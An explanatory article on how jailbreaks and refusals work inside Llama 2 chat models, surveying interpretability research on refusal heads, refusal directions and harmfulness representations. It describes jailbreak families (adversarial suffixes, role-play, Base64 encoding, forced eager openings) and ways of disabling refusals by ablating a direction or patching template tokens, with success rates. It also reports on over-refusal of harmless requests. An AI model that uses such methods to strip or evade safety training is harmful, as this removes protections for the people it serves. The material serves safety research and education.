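# How jailbreaks work inside Llama 2 chat models

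## What are Llama 2 chat, a jailbreak and a hidden state?

Llama 2 chat is a family of conversational language models that Meta released in July 2023. Meta trained the models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request to write a scam email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks also exist for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, but outsiders can see only the text that goes into and comes out of those models. Llama 2 chat is open-weight, which means Meta published its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights, run a jailbreak and record the calculations the model makes between the prompt and the answer.

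Those recordings can help show something the text alone cannot, which is whether a jailbroken model failed to detect that a request was harmful or detected the harm and answered anyway. Llama 2 is an old model, and Meta has retired its code (a later README is headed *(Deprecated) Llama 2*), but the published weights do not change, so a researcher can repeat a measurement from 2023 on exactly the same model.

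### How Meta trained the models to refuse

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, known as 7B, 13B and 70B. Meta also trained a 34B version but held it back because there wasn't enough time to red-team it, which means having people attack the model to find failures.

The Llama 2 chat models all began as base models, which learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across 2 trillion tokens of public text. Meta did not aggressively filter toxic material out of that text, partly because a model trained on hate speech may be better at detecting it. Touvron and colleagues also observed that models with less filtered training text needed fewer safety training examples to become reasonably safe. This would make sense if a model learns what is harmful mostly from pretraining and safety training then teaches it to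 refuse those things, but they did not test this explanation.

Meta began refusal training with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, along with safe answers, and Meta trained the model to reproduce those answers. After a few thousand of these safety demonstrations, Meta had enough to move on to the next method. The prompts included role play, misspellings, metaphors, false premises and languages other than English, so Llama 2 chat's training covered simple versions of several jailbreaks before its release.

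Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator wrote a prompt, compared answers from the model and picked the safer one. From many such choices Meta trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

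where *r* is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Meta built one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, because the two aims sometimes conflict, and then tuned the chat model towards answers that scored well. Only the 70B model generated the candidate answers for one part of this tuning, in which Meta kept the best of several samples and trained on it. The smaller models trained on the 70B model's selected answers, so the 7B model learned some of its refusals second-hand.

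The last safety training method was safety context distillation. Meta put a short safety text in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the safer answer, and then trained the model to give that answer to the same prompt *without* the safety text. Because the method sometimes produced vague, over-cautious replies, Meta used the safety reward model to check whether each new answer was an improvement. In effect, the training built the influence of a safety prompt into the weights. This matters for any experiment that adds or removes a safety prompt at run time, because removing the text does not remove what the model learned from similar texts.

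This caution also led to false refusals, where the model declines a legitimate request. They were rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05%) but much more common on a set of 210 borderline prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous while being harmless. A word such as "bomb" could be enough to trigger one. Refusals evidently depend partly on vocabulary, so a study that compares "harmful" with "harmless" prompts has to account for differences in wording.

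### The chat template and its missing system prompt

Software does not pass a user's message to Llama 2 chat bare. It wraps the message in a template, whose parts come in this order according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*:

1. a token that marks the start of the text;
2. a marker that opens the user's turn;
3. a system prompt, which is optional, between an opening and a closing marker of its own;
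4. the user's message;
5. a marker that closes the user's turn, after which the model begins its answer.

The system prompt therefore sits inside the user's turn, ahead of the message. Meta's original one was a safety system prompt, with instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta used this prompt in every evaluation of the chat models in its own paper.

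Meta later recommended against using the system prompt by default. In the README of its *Llama 2* code repository, it reported complaints about false refusals and cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as an example of what caused them. It kept the text of the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment.

So "Llama 2 chat" in a research paper can mean the model with or without the safety prompt. The prompt makes a small difference on direct harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues tested the 7B model on 400 of them and found that it gave a fully harmful answer to 2.75% without the prompt and to none with it. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), a paper on reducing false refusals, still calls the safety prompt the default Llama 2 system prompt.

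### Hidden states

Llama 2 chat is a transformer, a network that processes text through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

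$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state of token *t* after layer *l*. The attention term brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Each layer adds to the previous state rather than replacing it, so information that an early layer adds can remain readable many layers later, unless a later layer cancels it.

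Attention only looks backwards, which makes the end of the prompt the natural place to look. Two positions there recur throughout the research:

- The last instruction token is the final token of the user's message. Its hidden state can draw on the whole message, but on nothing after it.
- The last prompt token is the final token of the whole input, at the end of the marker that closes the user's turn. The model predicts the first word of its answer from here.

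Only a few template tokens separate the last instruction token from the last prompt token, and they carry no content. Most early studies measured hidden states only at the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues compared both positions and found that harmfulness mainly affects the hidden states at the last instruction token, while refusal mainly affects those at the last prompt token.

### Reading hidden states, and changing them

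Researchers can't interpret several thousand numbers per token per layer just by looking at them, so they need tools to summarise them. Some tools only read the hidden states and can show that a pattern in them occurs together with harm or refusal, which is correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers use other tools to change the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the answer changes too.

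The simplest reading tool is the difference of means. A researcher averages the hidden states of many harmful requests at one layer and position, does the same for harmless requests, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the last instruction token, gives the harmfulness direction. Comparing refused with accepted requests instead, usually at the last prompt token, gives the refusal direction. For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. If harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the harmfulness direction is (2, 0), and how harmful a new prompt looks depends only on the first number in its hidden state.

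Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, without using labels. Researchers usually plot the first two. If harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, the difference between them is among the largest in the data. If the clusters overlap, the two groups may still differ along a direction that the plot leaves out.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled hidden states and tests on new ones. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned an incidental difference in the data, for instance that the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes.

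The logit lens treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one and converts it into a ranking of possible next words. It can show the layer at which apologetic openings start to rank first. It is less reliable in early layers, whose states may not yet be in the form that the final step normally receives.

Steering is one of the tools that intervene. It adds a direction *v* to the hidden states while the model runs, usually after multiplying it by a strength α, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) to the hidden state (1, 1) of a harmless prompt gives (3, 1), the average for harmful prompts. If the model then refuses a harmless question, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal.

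Ablation removes something. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts whatever part of each hidden state lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. The toy state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). If refusals vanish, they depended on that direction. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* describes two equivalent ways of doing this, one during the run and one by editing the weights once and for all. Researchers can also ablate a component, such as a single part of an attention layer.

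In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, such as a plain request and its jailbroken version, and copy a hidden state or a component's output from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run that supplied the copy, the copied state or output carried the information that made the two answers differ.

Causal tools can also mislead, because strong steering can push the model into states that no real prompt would produce. Its behaviour in those states may be weak evidence of how an actual jailbreak works. The most convincing studies use both kinds of tool and check that the results agree.

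### The main families of attack

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful goal *G*, find any prompt *P* such that

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}$$

where LLM(*P*) is the model's answer and the judge decides whether that answer fulfils the goal. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which this happens, so it depends heavily on the judge. The cheapest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. Chao and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, against 90.3% for GPT-4 as judge. Its typical mistake was to see a jailbreak where the experts saw none. An answer that rambles harmlessly, after all, contains no apology.

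Attackers find their prompts in quite different ways:

- An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that an automated search finds and adds after the request. The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from July 2023. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how a change in the input would shift the output, to swap tokens until a compliant answer becomes likely. It needs access to the weights.
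- Role-play and story prompts set the request inside a persona, a scene or a piece of fiction. People wrote the early ones by hand and passed them around online.
- Some attacks rewrite the request into another task: a translation, a puzzle in code, a text to decode.
- Persuasion keeps the request in plain language but rephrases it with an argument for why the model should help.
- In automated refinement, a second language model drafts a jailbreak, receives the target's reply and revises the draft. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from October 2023, is the standard example.

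Where an attack puts its text matters when measuring hidden states. A suffix leaves the request intact but becomes the end of the user's message, so the last instruction token belongs to the suffix. A role-play prompt may surround the request with hundreds of other tokens. Persuasion or rewriting may replace the original wording entirely, so a changed hidden state could reflect the new wording as much as any effect on safety.

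### Two explanations from behaviour, and the question they leave

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential early account of why jailbreaks work, came out in the same month as Llama 2 but did not test it. It studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 without examining their internals, and proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

One explanation for jailbreaks is competing objectives. Training rewards a chat model for following instructions, producing plausible text and being safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For instance, an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an eager phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. When Wei and colleagues replaced the eager phrase with a plain greeting as a control, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers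 that the original attack had produced.

The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They answered some requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English, presumably because nobody had trained them to refuse requests in that form.

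Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tried, including all 32 in a set drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. The account was therefore a good guide to making jailbreaks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both categories. It is less complete as an explanation of why they work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for the failures insufficiently understood.

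The mismatched generalisation explanation doesn't specify what happens between reading a request and answering it. Given an encoded request, the model may decode the words without any internal sign that they ask for something harmful. Or that sign may appear as usual, but the learned link from harm to refusal may not carry over to encoded text. Both possibilities fit the explanation, and both produce the same answer.

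This gives two hypotheses about any successful jailbreak. The first is that the attack disrupts harmfulness recognition, meaning the information in the hidden states that separates harmful from harmless requests, so the model treats the request as harmless and answers it. The hidden state at the last instruction token should then resemble the hidden states for harmless requests. The second is that harmfulness recognition still works but the model fails to refuse. The hidden state at the last instruction token should then still resemble the hidden states for harmful requests, while the refusal signal at the last prompt token should be weak.

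Meta's red-teamers saw something like the second case before Llama 2 chat was finished. Some intermediate versions would remark that a subject was inappropriate to discuss and then provide the content anyway. Touvron and colleagues report that the latest models no longer did this. But a model that answers without any such remark may still have recognised the harm, and finding out requires examining its hidden states. Whether it recognises the harm could also depend on the attack, since a gibberish suffix and a well-told story have little in common apart from their result.

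## What happens inside Llama 2 chat when it refuses a plain harmful request?

Researchers need to know what an ordinary refusal looks like inside the model before they can tell what a jailbreak changes. *Refusal mechanisms*, which Arditi and Obeso posted on a research forum in December 2023, was an early attempt to find out. They searched Llama 2 7B chat for small parts that could turn a normal answer into a refusal. They found some, but the model kept refusing harmful requests when they removed them. In 2024, they and several colleagues looked instead for a direction in the hidden states, and removing it stopped most refusals.

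### Six attention heads that can trigger a refusal

Arditi and Obeso wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object. The harmful objects included a bomb, a gun and a virus, and the harmless ones included a pie, a sandwich and a teddy bear. Only the object varied, so any difference between the hidden states for the two sets of instructions should come from the object, not the phrasing. They used no system prompt.

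They measured refusal from the model's prediction for the first word of its answer:

$$\text{refusal score} = \text{logit}(\text{Sorry}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sure})$$

A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting all the scores into probabilities. A refusal score of 2 means "Sorry" is about seven times as likely as "Sure". The refusal score cleanly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

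They then used activation patching, copying hidden states from a harmful run into a harmless run, one layer and one token at a time, and checking whether the refusal score went up. It went up in two expected places. Copying an early hidden state at the object's token effectively changes "pie" to "bomb" in the prompt, and copying a late hidden state at the last prompt token transfers the model's decision to refuse.

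The score also rose at the opening bracket of the marker that closes the user's turn, in layers 5 to 15. This bracket comes right after the user's message and has no meaning of its own. When Arditi and Obeso copied its hidden state at layer 9 from the bomb prompt into the pie prompt, the model's full answer was a refusal to explain how to make a pie. Because the refusal was still about pies, the copied state must have carried over something that triggers refusal, but not the topic of bombs.

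The bracket must have received this information from earlier tokens through attention. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head can draw on different earlier tokens. Arditi and Obeso traced most of the effect to heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads scored above the cut-off they set, a patching score of 0.005.

Copying only those six heads' outputs from the harmful run produced a partial refusal. The model offered to help with the pie but warned that it could not give a recipe with illegal ingredients. Doubling the six outputs made the model refuse outright. It then also refused to explain how to make a quilt, a website or a teddy bear, saying of the teddy bear that it could not help create "any other living being". In some preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four refusal heads appeared every time.

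Arditi and Obeso also used the six heads to compute an early version of a refusal direction. For each head, they subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one direction. Adding it at the bracket in layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it there made the model start answering a request about biological weapons.

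From these results, Arditi and Obeso proposed that the early layers identify the task, the next layers compute whether it is harmful, and the later layers use both to produce the answer. The pie experiment is decent evidence that the task is represented separately, since the model still treated the task as pie-making while it refused. It is weaker evidence that the extra signal means "harmful", because the model refused every harmful prompt in the set and the signal could just as well mean "refuse". The refusal did call the pie harmful, but most Llama 2 chat refusals contain similar language. The write-up also supports its interventions with sample answers rather than refusal rates over a large set of prompts, and all the requests concern dangerous objects.

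### Why removing the heads did not stop refusals

Arditi and Obeso tested whether suppressing the six refusal heads would make the model answer requests it normally refuses. In one test, they ran harmful prompts but replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt. In another, they ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that other pathways can also trigger refusal, so the six heads are sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

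Subtracting the heads' average signal worked when removing the heads did not, most likely because the subtraction was stronger. A strong subtraction can take away more than the heads contributed. To use invented numbers, suppose the model refuses whenever the refusal signal is above 3, and that on a harmful prompt the six heads supply 4 and other components supply another 4. Removing the heads leaves 4, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 8 also cancels the other components' share, so the model answers. On a harmless prompt, where the signal starts at 0, adding 4 is enough to cause a refusal. The write-up does not give the strength of the subtraction, but an explanation like this would fit all the results.

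If a refusal head becomes less active during a jailbreak, that drop may not be why the model gave a harmful answer, because the model might have refused even without that head.

Refusal may depend more on some other heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) ranked the heads of Llama 2 7B chat by how much each affected the model's rejection of harmful queries. Ablating the heads it identified raised the attack success rate significantly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. The earlier search looked for heads that can start a refusal on a harmless prompt, while this one looked for heads whose removal weakens refusals of harmful prompts, and these need not be the same heads.

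*A replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* is the only independent replication of the six-head experiment, and it only partly succeeded. It repeated the steps on Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found a similar signal just after the object, in layers 8 to 15, with 11 heads passing the same cut-off of 0.005. Steering with those heads' contributions failed on the 2B model and needed a scaling factor above 26 on the 9B model. Steering with a plain difference vector induced refusal in both models, but neither method could suppress it. A refusal signal in the early-to-middle layers may therefore exist in models other than Llama 2, but the replication gives little evidence that a handful of heads controls refusal in them.

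*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that a simpler kind of suppression in Llama 2 chat models also involves many components. The researchers asked the models to complete a factual sentence truthfully but forbade them to say one particular word. When the forbidden word was the correct answer, the odds that the 7B model gave it fell by a factor of more than 1,000. The researchers split the model into 1,057 components (1,024 attention heads, 32 MLPs and the initial embedding) and patched them one after another in order of importance. It took 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLPs) to reproduce the full suppression in the 7B model, 36 in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model.

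The components also differed considerably. The most important head gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another head in the top 12 gave it 0.04%. If suppressing a single word takes dozens of dissimilar components, refusing a harmful request probably takes more than six.

### From heads to a direction

All these components add their outputs to the same hidden states, so a researcher can remove the refusal signal from the hidden states without knowing which components put it there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* with 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including all three Llama 2 chat models.

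They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. They computed the difference of means between the two sets at every layer and every template token after the user's message. This produced one candidate direction for each combination, and they had to choose one per model.

To compare candidates quickly, Arditi and colleagues used a new refusal metric. Each model tends to begin its refusals with the same few tokens. For Llama 2 chat there is only one, the first token of "I cannot". If *P* is the probability that the model begins with such a token, the metric is the log-odds of *P*:

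$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A value of 0 means an even chance of refusal, a positive value means refusal is likely, and a negative value means it is unlikely. Arditi and colleagues then tested each candidate on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions. They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered the metric most on harmful instructions, provided it met three conditions:

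- Adding it to harmless instructions had to bring the average metric above 0.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical, and the limit was 0.1.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. Near the end of the model, a direction might do no more than block the word "I", which would stop the usual refusal phrase without showing anything about how the model decides to refuse.

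Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its ability to cause and prevent refusal on 64 instructions, so new requests are a better test of it. In the ablation test, they removed the direction from every layer and token position while the models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Refusals fell in all 13 models and unsafe answers rose, as measured by a check for refusal phrases and by Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

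The addition test used 100 harmless Alpaca instructions and added the direction at the layer it came from. The models refused these instructions too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

### The results for the three Llama 2 models

In all three Llama 2 chat models, the chosen direction came from the last prompt token, but from quite different layers. The table gives the layer (counting from 0), the average refusal metric on the instructions used for selection after each intervention, and the attack success rate on new requests.

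| Model | Layer | Harmful requests, direction ablated | Harmless requests, direction added | Attack success rate after ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | −5.3 | +5.9 | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | −4.4 | +2.8 | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | +5.2 | 62.9% |

Both effects were large enough to reverse the model's usual response, since Arditi and colleagues had kept only harmful instructions that scored above 0 and harmless ones that scored below 0. For the 7B model, a metric of −5.3 means the model has about a 0.5% chance of starting its response with "I", and +5.9 means a chance of more than 99%.

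The attack success rates come from 159 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set with its own trained judge. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction by editing the weights so that no component's output could include it. Plain requests to the unedited models succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. Those models were tested with Meta's safety system prompt, which cuts the edited 7B model's rate from 79.9% to 22.6%. Even without the prompt, though, the unedited Llama 2 7B chat rarely complies with direct harmful requests.

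The edit did little other damage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 47.5 to 46.8, the 13B model's stayed at 53.6, and the 70B model's rose from 63.0 to 63.1. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.7 points. An edited Llama 3 8B could still write out a stock refusal sentence when asked to, so the edit does not simply block the words of a refusal.

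Ablating the direction succeeded where removing the six heads failed because it removes the signal from every layer and token, whichever component wrote it. When only the six heads are removed, other parts of the model can still supply the signal. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This is a fair description for the requests they tested, although a success rate of 61% in the 13B model means that roughly four in ten requests still did not get a harmful answer. Some of those answers may have been neither refusals nor harmful, as the paper found in other edited models.

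The experiment doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and they claim only to have shown that such a direction exists, not to have found the best way to extract it. They also found that harmful prompts already activate the direction in base models, which have had no safety training and do not refuse. They showed this for two Qwen models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, but not for Llama 2. If it also holds for Llama 2, safety training may have connected refusal to a signal the model had already learned from ordinary text, and the "refusal direction" would at least partly represent harmfulness.

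### Do all refusals use the same direction?

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 forum version of the work, explains the reasoning behind the tests. If all refusals pass through a single bottleneck, removing it should break the model's ability to refuse. The ablation results fit this prediction, but they would also fit a model with several refusal directions if the test requests used only one of them. Nearly all the harmful requests in these experiments were of one broad kind, asking for help with something dangerous, illegal or abusive.

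A later forum post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, first reproduced the 2024 method on a compressed copy of Llama 2 7B chat with its default system prompt. It then extracted one direction from safety-related requests, such as how to make explosives, and another from policy-related requests, such as demands that the model reveal hidden instructions. The best layers for the two directions were adjacent (12 and 13), but the directions were about 70 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.35).

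After the safety direction was ablated, the model accepted harmful safety requests but still refused the policy ones. This is the strongest part of the experiment because it shows that the directions differ in what they do as well as in where they point. However, one policy prompt asked for secret refusal keywords in the system prompt, and Llama 2's default system prompt doesn't contain any. A reply that the model cannot provide them may therefore be accurate, and could depend on something quite different from a safety refusal.

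The team also compared five kinds of harm, with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each. The directions fell into two groups:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cybercrime | 0.63 |
| Among self-harm, privacy breaches and fraud | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Between the two groups | 0.32 to 0.37 |

The team concluded that refusal is definitely not a single direction and probably has a shared core with additions for each domain. The first claim is too strong for the evidence. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a similarity of 0.32 indicates a good deal in common. The differences may also come partly from the subject matter, since an average over 20 prompts about weapons will contain information about weapons as well as about refusal. Separating the two would require ablating the weapons direction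 and testing fraud requests, which the team had not yet done. In a follow-up post, the team reports two nearly perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma but acknowledges that it cannot yet prove that geometrically distinct components have distinct causes.

In a larger study of newer models, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy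 or asked for more information.

Ablation did distinguish between types of refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the vague, unsupported or overly humanising requests. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, so the forum experiment is still the closest evidence for Llama 2, and its results agree with theirs. Steering appears to be a poor way to count refusal mechanisms, because different signals can produce the same behaviour.

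*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) broke refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B down into smaller features. Ablating the features aligned with one kind of refusal selectively reduced that kind. The paper also cites 2025 work that found several independent refusal directions, with the caveat that perpendicular directions are not always independent when researchers intervene on them.

In Llama 2 chat, the single direction explains the refusal of plain harmful requests well, but it explains refusal in general less well. Most jailbreak studies use plain harmful requests, so it is reasonable to measure a jailbreak's effect along this direction. A low reading shows that this signal is weak, but the model could still refuse for other reasons.

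## Does Llama 2 chat represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

The refusal direction may partly represent harmfulness, because researchers usually extract it by comparing groups of requests that differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues looked for harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse. They tested Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, and concluded that all three represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The evidence for Llama 2 is good but mostly correlational, because they report their most important causal experiment only for the other two models.

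### What the closing tokens contribute

Zhao and colleagues first deleted the template tokens that follow the user's message, so each model had to start its answer right after the last instruction token. They took the requests from AdvBench, a public collection of plain harmful requests, and counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a refusal.

| Model | Refusal rate with closing tokens | Refusal rate without them |
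|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often without the closing tokens, which suggests that part of the refusal signal forms at those tokens. Llama 2 changed the least and still refused more than four requests in five, so it can produce most of its refusals from the user's message alone.

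The drop may also overstate how many harmful answers the model gave. When the researchers asked Llama 2 for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things against their will, it started writing about magicians. The response contains no refusal phrase but isn't obviously harmful. A prompt without its closing marker is also unlike the prompts in chat training, and the model may partly be continuing the user's text instead of answering it.

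Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, had already proposed that chat models rely too heavily on the closing tokens to decide whether to refuse. They tested six models: Llama 2 7B chat, two Gemma 2 models, two models from the Llama 3 family and Mistral 7B. They measured how much attention each head gave, at the last prompt token, to the user's message and to the closing tokens. Compared with harmless requests of the same length, harmful requests tended to have less attention on the message and more on the closing tokens.

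Leong and colleagues also ran a patching experiment, because attention patterns alone don't show what information the model uses. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information that its attention heads read from earlier tokens with information from a harmless request. They did this for either the message tokens or the closing tokens. Replacing the information from the closing tokens in just a few important heads moved the final hidden state a long way towards compliance, while replacing the information from the message tokens had little effect.

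The words of the request may still matter, because the closing tokens still held information from the original harmful message after the researchers replaced the message's own information. The experiment therefore cut only the direct route from the message to the last prompt token, and its small effect suggests that most of the relevant information travels through the closing tokens. This fits a 2023 experiment on Llama 2, in which Arditi and Obeso could trigger a refusal by copying the hidden state of a single bracket in the closing marker.

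Leong and colleagues then kept the harmless information in place at the closing tokens while the models wrote full answers to harmful requests. The models complied about as often as they did under three jailbreak methods, and sometimes more often, although the prompts still contained the original requests. Llama 2 refuses 85.3% of requests when the closing tokens are deleted, but deleting them only removes a source of information, while patching them supplies false evidence that the request is harmless.

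Leong and colleagues also examined real jailbreaks, though only on Llama 3 8B. They built a probe at each closing token from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Successful attacks lowered the probe's reading at every closing token. Under failed attacks, the reading at the last few tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an ordinary harmful request. They interpret the low readings as a loss of harmfulness information. But researchers normally extract the refusal direction in the same way and at the same tokens, so the readings could equally show a loss of the refusal signal. To distinguish the two, a study needs to measure the hidden states before the closing tokens begin.

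### Prompts that separate harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues used refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests as reference groups. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each group to find its centre. They then checked which centre was closer to the hidden states of requests for which the model had behaved unexpectedly.

The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words. One asks how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. Accepted harmful requests were harder to find because the models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers added requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.

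If harm determines where the hidden states lie, an accepted harmful request should be close to the refused harmful ones. If refusal determines it, the same request should be close to the accepted harmless ones. The result depended on the token:

| Requests | Closer centre at the last instruction token | Closer centre at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
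| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The hidden states mainly group by harm at the last instruction token, but by whether the model is about to refuse at the last prompt token. All three models showed this reversal on average, although individual requests varied. The researchers also checked two tokens before the last instruction token and all the closing tokens. The last instruction token was the only position where, in every model, both the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless requests it refused lay where harm would predict.

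The way the researchers chose accepted harmful requests weakens the comparison a little. According to the paper's appendix, they chose them by the model's behaviour at the position they were studying. The group at the last instruction token may therefore include requests that the model answers only when the template's closing tokens are missing. The model would refuse those requests with the full template, so it is less surprising that they resemble other refused harmful requests.

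The models also differed in the layer at which the refusal pattern appeared. At the last prompt token, Llama 3 and Qwen2 grouped requests by refusal from early layers, but Llama 2 did so only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is less capable and needs more layers to compute whether to refuse, but they did not test this. Arditi and Obeso found a refusal-triggering signal at the closing marker's opening bracket as early as layer 5, so the delay may also come from the time information takes to move through the marker. A study that reads only the early layers of Llama 2 at the last prompt token could miss a refusal pattern that appears only later.

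### Scoring harmfulness and refusal

To compare individual requests, Zhao and colleagues turned closeness into a score. For a hidden state *h* at layer *l*, the harmfulness score is

$$s^l(h)=\cos(h,\mu^l_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu^l_{\text{harmless}})$$

where each μ is the centre of a group at the last instruction token. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, so the score is positive when the hidden state points more towards the harmful centre.

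Suppose a model has one layer and two numbers per hidden state, with a harmful centre at (3, 1) and a harmless centre at (1, 3). A request with the hidden state (2.5, 1.5) has a cosine of about 0.98 with the harmful centre and 0.76 with the harmless one. Its score is the difference, about +0.22. A request with the hidden state (1.5, 2.5) scores about −0.22.

The full harmfulness score is the average over all *L* layers:

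$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}s^l(h^l_{\text{inst}})$$

The refusal score works the same way, except that it compares hidden states at the last prompt token with the centres of refused and accepted requests. Averaging gives one number per request but hides differences between layers. For example, a request that scored +0.3 in half the layers and −0.2 in the other half would average +0.05.

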